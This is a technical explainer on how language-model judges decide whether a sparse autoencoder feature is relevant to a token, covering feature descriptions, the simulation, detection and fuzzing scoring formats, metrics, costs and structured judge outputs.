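# Language Models as Judges of Whether a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Is Relevant to a Token

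## Sparse autoencoder features and three meanings of "relevant"

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model to make that activity easier to read. It converts the list of numbers the model computes at one point in a text into a much longer list that is almost all zeros. The few non-zero entries often correspond to something a person can name, such as idioms, the Golden Gate Bridge or mistakes in code. Each position in the longer list is a feature, and the number in that position is the feature's activation at that point in the text.

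A single sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers usually have one language model (the explainer) write a short description of each feature and another (the judge) decide whether a feature is relevant to a particular token in a passage. The judge answers yes or no and may add written reasons. Its answer can be right in one sense and wrong in another, because "relevant" can mean that the feature is active at the token, that the description fits the token, or that the feature changes what the model being studied writes next.

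### From tokens to features

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the model represents every token as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vector reflects both the token and the text before it, so "bank" has a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The individual numbers are usually hard to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from the hypothesis that a model stores concepts as directions in the space of these vectors, and fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. If so, finding a concept means finding a direction rather than a single coordinate, and an autoencoder can do this without anyone listing the concepts in advance.

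It has two halves. The encoder turns the model's vector x into a list of activations f(x), and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x, written x̂. The equations below follow McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the paper behind Google's open autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. Row i of W_enc works like a template for feature i. The better x matches it, the higher the feature's raw score. The function σ then sets most scores to zero. The simplest version, ReLU, zeroes the negative scores. Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own positive threshold and zeroes any score that does not exceed it. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) applies one of these autoencoders to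 a Gemma 3 model, turning each vector of 2,560 numbers into scores for 16,384 features.

The decoder computes x̂ by multiplying each feature's activation by the corresponding column of W_dec, then summing the results and adding a constant. A feature with zero activation therefore contributes nothing to x̂ at that token.

What keeps most features at zero is the quantity that training minimises:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

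The squared term grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The term ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the non-zero activations, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Many of the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders penalise deviation from a target count instead, while Templeton and colleagues penalised the total size of the activations. With either method, only a small fraction of the features are active at a typical token. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and in all of them fewer than 300 features were active at an average token. The targets in Gemma Scope 2 range from 10 to 150 active features, in autoencoders with between about 16,000 and a million features.

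The reconstruction is incomplete. The Claude autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so some of what the model computes at a token may not belong to any feature, and judgments about features would miss it.

### Where descriptions come from

That training objective does not involve words. A trained autoencoder identifies each feature by a number and computes its activation on every token of a text. A person or an automated method has to name the feature.

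Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, put delimiters around the active tokens, and listed the activation strengths after each passage. They gave all this to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and told it to summarise the common pattern briefly and not to list alternatives. One worked example in the prompt has delimiters around the idioms "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the sample answer describes common idioms that convey positive sentiment.

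A feature's description depends a good deal on which passages the explainer is given. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations produced a description of buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activations produced a broader description that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. A judge using the broader description correctly sorted 93% of test passages into active and inactive, against 74% with the narrower one. But for a feature that responds to food and leftovers, the strongest examples worked better. They gave a clear description and 89% accuracy, while the mixed sample gave a vague sentence about prepositions and articles, and 54% accuracy.

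A description can also summarise how a feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods that give the explainer no passages. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other turns the feature up while the model processes random text, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. The paper gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition but raises the probability of words related to war. Together, these two facts suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A description based on only one of them would mislead a judge at some tokens.

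People could in principle do all of this work, but there is too much of it. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the first Gemma Scope release contained more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. At one minute per feature, a person working full time would need about 250 years to look at each one once. Paulo and colleagues estimated that describing a million features automatically would cost $200. Questions about particular tokens multiply the work further, since a page of 1,000 tokens with 100 active features per token contains 100,000 feature-token pairs.

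### Firing, fit and effect

Suppose someone points at a token and asks whether feature 6510 is relevant to it.

Under one reading, a feature is relevant to a token if it fires there, meaning that its activation is above zero or some other cutoff. This can be checked by running the model on the text, applying the encoder and reading off the activation. Only the choice of cutoff is a matter of opinion. Templeton and colleagues found that the text matched the description less well as activations got weaker, and they did not expect very weak activations to mean much. Counting every non-zero activation as firing gives a different answer key from counting only the top few per cent.

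Fit is whether a feature's description suits a token in its context. The best available way to judge this is to ask careful people who understand the description and can see enough of the text. They may disagree, especially where the description is vague. Fit depends on the description as much as on the feature, so rewriting the description can change the answer even though the activation stays the same.

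A feature is relevant in the sense of effect if removing it or changing its strength would change the model's output at that point. To test this, the experimenter runs the model with and without the intervention, having first chosen what to change, which output to measure and how large a difference counts. Removing a feature tests whether the model was using it at that token, while amplifying it tests what the feature can do. The two tests can give different results, because setting a feature to zero where it is already zero does nothing, but amplifying it there may have a large effect. When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, in a conversation that did not otherwise activate it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

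Evidence that a feature fires on a token or fits it does not establish that the feature affects the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues used examples of buggy code to show that one feature responds to a wide range of programming errors, and ran separate interventions to test whether it also influences behaviour. They found that it does, since turning it up on correct code made the model produce an error message. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that, in other models, the features that respond to an input are often not the ones that influence the output.

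In the basic set-up, a judge receives only a passage and a description of the feature. It does not have the vector x, the encoder or the activation, and it cannot run the model with the feature removed, so it can directly assess only fit. Its answers about firing depend on the assumption that the feature is active wherever its description applies and nowhere else. Its answers about effect also depend on the assumption that the feature pushes the output in the direction its description names. Rewording the question to concern a whole passage or a single marked token does not give the judge access to the feature's activation or effect.

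Researchers often score the judge by whether its verdicts match the feature's activations, so published scores don't measure only how well the judge reads. Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a classifier that should separate passages where the feature is active from passages where it is not, and the judge applies the classifier. When a verdict disagrees with the activation, the judge may have misread the passage. But the description may also be poor, or the feature may fire erratically, and then the judge can be marked wrong for a correct reading. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), raises the reverse concern that a high score in simulation, where a model predicts activations from a description, may reflect the predicting model's skill with patterns rather than a good description.

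### One sentence, three features

The example below uses the token "short" in the sentence "After the meeting she took a short walk by the river". The sentence and the numbers are invented. The last column gives the probability that the model assigns to "walk" as the next token when the feature is set to zero. Without any intervention, this probability is 12%.

| Description of the feature | Activation at "short" | Fires | Fits | Probability of "walk" after removal |
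|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words for a brief time or a small distance | 8.1 | yes | yes | 7% |
| Short selling and other bets on falling share prices | 0.6 | yes | no | 12% |
| Words that begin with the letter S | 0 | no | yes | 12% |

The brief-time feature gives no trouble. A judge that says yes is right on every reading.

A sensible judge would say the short-selling feature is not relevant, since nobody in the sentence is trading shares, but the feature is active. Perhaps the explainer saw only the passages with the strongest activations, all of them financial, and missed a weaker response to the word in general. Real features show the same pattern. The Golden Gate Bridge feature appears to be weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure is weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. Templeton and colleagues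 could not say whether such cases come from imperfect descriptions, flaws in the autoencoder, or the model representing a weak match with a weak activation.

The letter-S feature is the most awkward, because "short" begins with S but the feature's activation is zero. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a very similar case. In an autoencoder for the Gemma 2 2B model, feature 6510 seemed to track tokens beginning with S. It was active on the other S-words in the sample prompt but stayed at zero on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Removing feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter far more than removing any other feature did. Removing only the part of 1085 that did not point in the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

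They call this absorption and trace it to the penalty on active features. Because "short" always begins with S, the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by encoding the first letter in the feature for the word. This is a problem for a judge, because the feature whose description fits the token does not fire on it, and the feature that affects spelling would naturally be described as "the word 'short'", with no mention of spelling.

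In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature is inactive on text that fits it, without using descriptions. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a feature was active, had it write ten similar ones, and checked whether the feature was active on those. In an autoencoder with a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. People compared the new passages on which the feature was inactive with the originals, without knowing which were which, and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine activating passages.

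Human readers confirm that the mismatch is real, but it affects half or more of the passages for about 6% of the well-described features in that test. The true share could be higher. Tian and colleagues kept 2,061 of their original 10,000 features, dropping those with too few examples and those that stopped firing when the passages were cut short, and they note that this may have favoured simpler features.

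### The basic measures

Most of the studies in effect compare a judge's verdicts with an answer key. If the key records whether the feature fires on the token, the measures work as follows.

- Precision is the share of the judge's yes answers that fall on tokens where the feature is active.
- Recall is the share of active tokens to which the judge says yes.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the active tokens judged correctly and the inactive tokens judged correctly. Guessing gives 0.5.
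- Area under the curve (AUC) applies when the judge gives a graded score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen active token scores higher than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is again chance.
- Pearson correlation compares two lists of numbers, such as predicted and actual activations. It divides their covariance by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from −1 to 1.

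Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a toy case to show why precision and recall should be used together. A unit is active on pictures of pets, and there are six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" gets perfect recall, since every picture that activates the unit shows an animal, but its precision is only 0.5. "Dog" gets perfect precision and a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. They also warn that the names "precision" and "recall" swap if a study treats the concept as the truth and the activation as the prediction, as some papers do.

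The share of active tokens in the test set affects a judge's score as much as the formula does. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text. Suppose a feature fires at 100 tokens out of 100,000, and a judge outputs "yes" for 90 of those and for 1% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 0.945, but its precision is about 8%, because it also outputs "yes" for 999 tokens where the feature is inactive. On a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the same judge would have a precision of about 99%.

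## Forms of the question put to the judge

Depending on the format, the judge answers for each token, a whole passage, or a few marked words, and gives either a number or a yes or no. The same description can score very well in one format and badly in another.

### Simulation

The oldest format was developed for neurons, the individual units of a language model, rather than for sparse autoencoder features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. They then gave GPT-4 a description and a new text and had it predict how strongly the neuron would respond at each token.

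The prompt opens with brief instructions: each neuron looks for one particular thing, activations run from 0 to 10, and most are 0. A few solved examples follow, then the description, then the text with one token per line and the word "unknown" next to each. The judge doesn't have to write anything. While a language model reads, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the researchers can go to each "unknown" and read off how much probability the model gave to each number. The predicted activation at token t is a weighted average:

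â_t = Σ k · p_t(k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, 10

Here p_t(k) is the share of the probability on the number k. If the model puts 60% on 0, 30% on 5 and 10% on 10, the prediction is 2.5.

The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations, computed over the pooled tokens of all passages. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the score unchanged (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*), so the judge has to get the pattern of activations right but not their scale.

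Most neuron descriptions scored poorly on this test. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to sparse autoencoder features. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4 because OpenAI's public interface returned the necessary probabilities only for the weaker model. They scored each feature on ten fragments of 64 tokens, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. A purely random sample of the same size, 640 tokens, would probably contain no strong activation for most features. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, give the same reason for mixing top and random passages in the neuron work.

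Choosing passages this way favours descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that published an early account of the newer formats in July 2024, used the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description mentions only the word "stop", the judge will predict a high activation at every "stop". In passages selected for high activations, nearly all of those predictions will be right, so the correlation stays high.

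Simulation is still in use. In 2026, Chen ran it with Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. Chen asked Jev a separate question about each token, with ten ordered levels as the possible answers, and took the probability-weighted average level as the predicted activation. The average correlation across 49 features of GPT-2 Small was 0.331. On the same inputs, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 with the older method, which puts all the tokens in one prompt. The models also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompt format alone.

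A pooled correlation also gives a judge some credit for predicting higher numbers in the right passages, even if it cannot tell which tokens in them matter. Chen attributes only 0.045 of Jev's correlation to differences between passages, and 0.285 to differences between tokens within a passage.

### A rubric from 0 to 3

For the Claude features described earlier, Templeton and colleagues wanted to know whether the concept in the description was really present where the feature was active. They gave Claude 3 Opus the description and a passage with the active text highlighted, and had it choose one of four levels:

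- **0:** the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage, compared with ordinary internet text.
- **1:** the feature is related to the passage, but only vaguely, or not near the highlighted text.
- **2:** the feature is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to what stands close to it.
- **3:** the feature cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

The comparison with ordinary internet text is presumably meant to rule out descriptions that are too general to be informative. Without it, a judge could call "English prose" relevant to nearly all of the many web pages it describes.

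Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which the researchers had picked because their meanings were straightforward. The researchers plotted how often each rating occurred at each activation strength and checked some of the ratings by hand. At high activations, the ratings were all near the top of the scale.

Every passage in this test came from text where the feature was active. The ratings therefore measure how often the description fits when the feature is active. They don't measure how often the feature is active when the description fits, which Templeton and colleagues found hard to measure because they had no unbiased way to produce text about a given concept. As a basic check, they ran the model on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation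 of any feature.

The rubric becomes a yes-or-no question if we pick a level and count every rating at or above it as yes. Picking a different level changes what the question means. The table uses invented passages and the description "the Golden Gate Bridge", with the highlighted word in bold.

| Passage | Level | Yes means 3 | Yes means 2 or more | Yes means 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We drove over the Golden Gate **Bridge** at dawn | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
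| The **ferry** passed under the Golden Gate Bridge | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| **Parking** was expensive, and it took us another hour on foot to reach the Golden Gate Bridge | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Fold in the **flour** and stir | 0 | no | no | no |

A cutoff of 3 tests whether the feature is relevant to the highlighted word, whereas a cutoff of 1 tests whether it is relevant to the passage. At 1, "parking" counts as a hit because a bridge is mentioned later. A report that a feature is "relevant" to 80% of its active tokens is hard to interpret unless it gives the cutoff.

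The cut also discards the order of the levels. Suppose two features each get a 3 on half of their tokens. On the rest, one gets a 2, perhaps because it responds to neighbouring words, and the other gets a 0. With the cut at 3 they get the same score, though the second feature's description is clearly worse. Some information is lost even before the cut, because level 2 covers both a weak match at the token and a good match next to it. Telling these apart requires two questions, one about the strength of the match and one about its position.

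A little evidence suggests that a coarser scale makes predictions worse. Chen compared Jev with the GPT-4 predictions from 2023 on 400 neurons, using rank correlation, which measures only whether the predictions put tokens in the right order. With ten levels, Jev averaged 0.074 and GPT-4 0.083, a gap that could be due to chance. With four levels, Jev trailed by 0.016, which was statistically significant. These figures are all tiny, so the evidence is weak.

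*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four scores, one of which, *purity*, uses a three-level scale. The judge labels ordinary text samples 0, 1 or 2 for the concept. The researchers then rank the samples by the feature's activation and use average precision to measure whether those with the concept rank highest. This treats the judge's labels as correct and tests the activation against them, whereas the other scores do the reverse. Average precision needs yes-or-no labels, so the middle label has to be counted as either yes or no.

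### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues asked the judge only whether a feature was active, not how strongly. They argued that because features are so sparse, most of the variation in an activation is between on and off, so predicting the exact strength adds little. Testing a description as a classifier also requires plenty of text where the feature is inactive, which simulation had largely left out. For their main comparisons, they scored each feature on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones.

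In *detection*, the judge reads a description of a feature and five passages in random order, then returns a list with a 1 for each passage that contains what the description names and a 0 for each of the others. No tokens are marked in the passages, so the judge can label a passage correctly without knowing which token the feature responds to.

In *fuzzing*, the five passages have some tokens marked with delimiters. The judge returns 1 if the marked tokens are instances of the description and 0 if they aren't. The score for either format is usually accuracy or balanced accuracy, but Van der Ben and colleagues use AUC.

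Under the wording of the fuzzing prompt, a passage counts as correct only if every marked token fits. If a judge accepts each properly marked token with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it will accept a passage with one mark 90% of the time, but a passage with four marks only about 66% of the time. A feature that fires on long phrases could therefore score worse than one that fires on single words, even if its description is equally good. The judge also gives a single verdict for the whole set of marks, so a 0 does not show which token was wrong.

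Putting five items in one prompt saves tokens, but the judge then sees them side by side. A borderline passage could look better next to four irrelevant ones than next to four perfect ones. Paulo and colleagues shuffle the items, which should prevent a systematic bias towards active or inactive passages, but the five answers are still not independent.

The detection prompt first instructs the judge to decide which examples have the feature, but then defines 1 as "correctly labeled" and 0 as "the tokens are mislabeled", although detection has no labelled tokens. This wording evidently comes from the fuzzing prompt, where it makes sense. Van der Ben and colleagues were still using it in 2026. A capable judge can probably work out the task from the solved examples in the prompt, but anyone adapting the prompt for questions about single tokens should remove the wording.

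The fuzzing prompt describes the passages as text that contains the feature, some of it wrongly marked, which may be false. The description was accurate for EleutherAI's first version. For each tenth of the activation range, the group took seven active passages and marked the right tokens in five and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. A 0 therefore meant that the passage contained the feature but the wrong tokens were marked. The judge, Llama 3 70B, did very badly on the wrongly marked passages, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. In the later pipelines that Chen examined, the negatives are passages where the feature is inactive, with some tokens marked. This test is easier because the judge can often reject a passage by its topic without considering the marks. Chen also found that the marks often give the answer away.

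### The "tight end" example

Both prompts contain solved examples for the same description: words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end. Three sentences appear in both. The table gives all of them in shortened form, with the official answers.

| Sentence | Detection answer | Words marked for fuzzing | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | 1 | tight end | 1 |
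| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington speaks to the | 0 | defensive; to the | 0 |
| Line, with tackle Byron Bell and guard Amini | 1 | line; tackle; tackle; guard | 1 |
| Months in *The Lord of the Rings* | 0 | not used | |
| Videos not eligible for ads | 0 | not used | |
| Offensive line coaches are large, demanding men | not used | about; men | 0 |
| Running backs; defensive end Carroll Phillips | not used | running backs; end | 1 |

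So the detection answers are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the fuzzing answers, in the order of the original prompt, are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

The Gronkowski sentence is easy to judge in both formats. The LSU sentence gets 0 in fuzzing because "to the" is marked but is unrelated to football positions, and one incorrect mark is enough for a 0. "Defensive" might have passed if it had been the only marked word.

In detection, the same sentence has no marks, so wrong marks can't explain why it gets 0. It mentions a defensive end, which is a football position. The sentence about a tackle and a guard gets 1, although neither is a tight end. Both sentences should get 1 if the description covers football positions in general, and 0 if it covers only tight ends. In the fuzzing answers, however, "end" in "defensive end" counts as a correct mark. The answers may well match where some real feature was active, but a person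 with only the description could not derive them. These examples are meant to teach the judge the task, but they leave it unclear how to read "related to" and "specifically".

The negatives also differ between fuzzing and detection. All five fuzzing sentences are about football, so the judge has to look at the marks. Two of the three detection negatives are about fantasy novels and advertising rules, so a judge can reject them just by recognising that they are not about football.

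### What each format costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring descriptions on 100 passages per feature, with prices for 100,000 features.

| Format | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
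| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Prices have changed since, but the cost ratios come from the token counts. Simulation with all tokens in one prompt costs at least five times as much as fuzzing or detection. It also needs the model's probabilities for tokens inside the prompt, which the providers of the best closed models did not offer. Researchers who use such a model have to simulate one token at a time, at around 30 times the cost. The estimates leave out any discount for reusing input, though much of it is the same in every prompt.

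Even the cheap formats cost more than writing the descriptions. Descriptions cost $200 per million features, and fuzzing with Llama 70B costs about 34 times as much.

Simulation is also harder for the judge. Given the same descriptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 70B both had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, and Llama 8B had 0.70. Their median simulation scores were 0.33 for Claude, 0.29 for Llama 70B and 0.26 for Llama 8B. These models are all from 2024, and the gaps between current models could be quite different.

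### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed several scores for the same 800 descriptions and used Spearman (rank) correlations to compare how the scores ranked them. Two of the scores don't involve asking the judge a question. The *embedding* score converts the description and each passage to vectors and measures their similarity. *Surprisal* measures how much the description helps a language model predict the words of the passage.

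| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation scores agree fairly well, and both depend on picking out the right tokens. Detection scores agree with embedding and surprisal scores, which depend on recognising the right kind of passage. The correlation between detection and simulation is only 0.44, so a researcher who kept the best tenth of descriptions by one score would discard many that scored well on the other. A better judge raises this correlation slightly. On a smaller set of 100 features, it rose from 0.31 to 0.38 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama 70B as the simulator.

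The choice of format may matter less for comparing whole autoencoders. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) used both simulation and fuzzing to compare ordinary autoencoders with nested ones, in which a small autoencoder forms the first part of a larger one. The ordinary ones scored higher on both, though only slightly in fuzzing. But someone asking about a particular feature at a particular token can't rely on averages, because individual features can differ greatly.

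One such feature, from an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, is described as relating to verbs that link a subject to further information, often in a formal tone. It scored 0.9 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature is active on "is" in sentences like "this is technically correct syntax". In fuzzing, the judge recognises the marked "is" as a linking verb and correctly says yes, and it correctly says no when random words are marked. In detection, it has to identify the active passages among English sentences, most of which contain a linking verb. It wrongly accepted a sentence containing "is better in the long run" and rejected genuine examples.

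The description gives the right kind of word but leaves out the context in which the feature responds to it, so the fuzzing score of 0.9 is a misleading guide to single tokens. A judge with this description would tend to say yes to any ordinary "is", even though the feature would often be inactive. Fuzzing seldom reveals this mistake because random marks rarely land on an inactive "is".

The other feature responds to web addresses, and its description mentions links with query parameters, the part of an address that requests specific data. It scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation. The scales differ, with chance at 0.5 for fuzzing and 0 for simulation, but typical scores with Llama 70B were 0.76 and 0.29, so this description did far better than usual in fuzzing and well below usual in simulation. In fuzzing, the judge sees a marked piece of either a link or something else, and only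 has to recognise a link. In simulation, it has to predict whether the domain, the question mark, a parameter name or a number activates the feature, and the description doesn't contain that information.

Both failures involve token-level questions that fuzzing appears to test but mostly doesn't. The missing cases are inactive tokens of the right kind for linking verbs, and inactive tokens inside the right passage for web addresses.

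### Asking about one token

*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (Schulz and Fallows, 2025) uses the most direct form of the question, asking whether a word is an example of a concept. The judge, Llama 3 8B, reads a sentence, a word from it and a candidate concept. The instructions add that the concept may concern the word's meaning or its structural role in the text, and they end with "Be confident". The judge must answer "Rating: 0" or "Rating: 1".

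The researchers write the word "Rating:" themselves, so the only thing left for the model to supply is the digit. They compare the model's logits for the two digits, which are the raw scores it computes before turning them into probabilities. If z₁ is the logit for "1" and z₀ the logit for "0", the usual way to get a probability of yes is:

m = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₀))

Equal logits give a score of 0.5, and a logit for "1" that is 2 higher than the other gives 0.88. The score keeps some of the information that a yes or no would lose, and a researcher can choose a stricter or looser cut-off afterwards. However, the scores may not be calibrated probabilities, and telling the model to be confident could push them towards 0 or 1.

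Schulz and Fallows used the format to search for descriptions. If f(t) is 1 where the feature is active and 0 elsewhere, each candidate gets the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ [ f(t) log m(t) + (1 − f(t)) log(1 − m(t)) ]

over n tokens. At an active token, a judge that gives yes a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.1 adds about 2.3. The description starts as a blend of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Gradient descent then shifts the blend in whatever direction lowers the loss, with two extra terms that favour a single, natural-sounding token. For an artificial feature that was active on names of animals, the blend settled on "animal" after about 500 steps. For numbers it settled on "number", and for Chinese text on the Chinese word for "Chinese".

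The wording is narrower than "relevant". A leash is related to dogs but isn't an example of a dog, so the answer to this question should be no, whereas a judge using the 0 to 3 rubric could give a 2. The prompt also identifies the token only by its spelling, so in "she left the bank and sat on the river bank", a question about "bank" could refer to either occurrence. The researchers acknowledge that the format suits features that are clearly on or off at individual tokens. Features that track repetition or connections across a long text would need a different prompt.

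Asking about every token separately also takes many questions. A hundred passages of 32 tokens require 3,200 questions per feature, compared with 20 prompts for fuzzing. The format makes more sense when someone has a reason to ask about a few particular tokens.

Two of the searches failed. When the feature was active only on mammals, the method returned "animal", because the training text contained few animals that weren't mammals, so the broader word fit almost as well. When the text included more birds, fish and other non-mammals, the method returned "mamm", a fragment of the right word.

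The other failure was a feature for palindromes, words that read the same backwards. The search ended on the word "a". Schulz and Fallows then gave the judge the correct label, "palindrome", and found that it still could not reliably tell which words were palindromes. This may be because models read words as tokens rather than letter by letter. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and a current judge might handle palindromes easily, but any judge will have some concepts it can name but not apply. For those concepts, a correct description can get the same low score as a bad one. To tell the two cases apart, one can test the judge on words whose correct answers are already known, as Schulz and Fallows did.

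## Written reasons and structured answers

The detection and fuzzing prompts tell the judge to return only a list of 0s and 1s. A program can easily count the entries, but the list doesn't show why the judge got an answer wrong. Many other language-model judges instead fill in a schema, a fixed set of named fields that each have a type or a list of permitted values. One field can hold the verdict and another the judge's reasons.

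### What a record contains

AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, a page of prompts for judging chatbot replies, shows a common design. Several of the prompts ask the judge for JSON with a "reasoning" field followed by an "answer" field. The answer must be one of a few listed phrases, which software converts to a number. One prompt also allows "Not applicable", which produces no score.

The same design would work for features. This invented record uses the short-selling feature and the short-walk sentence from the earlier example.

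```json
{
  "feature": 20417,
  "description": "Short selling and other bets on falling share prices",
  "text": "After the meeting she took a <<short>> walk by the river",
  "token_position": 7,
  "reasons": "The marked word gives the length of a walk. Nothing in the sentence concerns shares, prices or trading.",
  "relevant": "no",
  "activation": 0.6
}
```

A program supplies the first four fields. The judge writes "reasons" and "relevant", and "relevant" must be "yes", "no" or "cannot_tell". The program adds the activation only after the judge has answered, because a judge that saw the number could copy the answer from it. The program uses the token position to look up the right activation when a word occurs twice.

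This verdict is correct about whether the description fits the token but wrong about whether the feature fires on it. The written reasons show that the judge understood the sentence, so the mismatch must come from the description or the feature. A schema can't prevent such mismatches because it controls only the form of the answer, and the prompt still has to define what "relevant" means.

### Why the order of the fields matters

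A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Let x be the prompt, r the reasons and v the verdict. If the reasons come first, the probability of a verdict is

P(v | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(v | x, r), summed over all the reasons the model might write.

If the verdict v comes first, the model picks it using only the input x, then writes reasons that depend on both x and v. Reasons written afterwards can support or contradict the verdict, but only reasons written first can change it.

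A judge's written reasons sometimes contradict its first answer. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small open models choose the better of two responses. When a model opened with a verdict, it then argued for and settled on the other response in 0 to 5.5% of cases, depending on the model. Software that stores the first answer would record the verdict the model later reversed.

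Many recent models reason at length before they write any part of the answer. For these models, the order of the fields in the answer affects only the recorded reasons. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that such a model, when limited to ten tokens, uses all ten on reasoning and never reaches a verdict.

Any earlier field can influence a later one, not just the reasons. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges rated explanations that other models had given for denied requests. One judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated overall quality with an AUC of 0.94 when it first rated whether following the explanation would get the request allowed, and 0.89 when it answered the quality question alone. Similarly, asking about the passage's topic first in a feature schema could shift the judge's answer about the marked token.

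### Does reasoning first make judges more accurate?

No published experiment appears to have compared giving reasons before the verdict, giving them after it, and giving only a verdict when judging whether a feature is relevant to a token. The controlled evidence comes from other judging tasks, mostly grading chatbot answers.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen 3 models that can run with or without a reasoning stage. The models judged which of two responses was better, and the table gives their accuracy in per cent.

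| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no reasoning stage | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 4B, with a rubric instead | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| 4B, reasoning stage | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |
| 0.6B, no reasoning stage | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 0.6B, reasoning stage | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |

Reasoning added about 10 points on average for the larger model while using less than twice the computation. Nearly all of the gain came from the difficult comparisons. The smallest model stayed below chance on hard chat and safety even with reasoning. On safety, where the right answer depends on a policy, a written rubric helped more than reasoning did.

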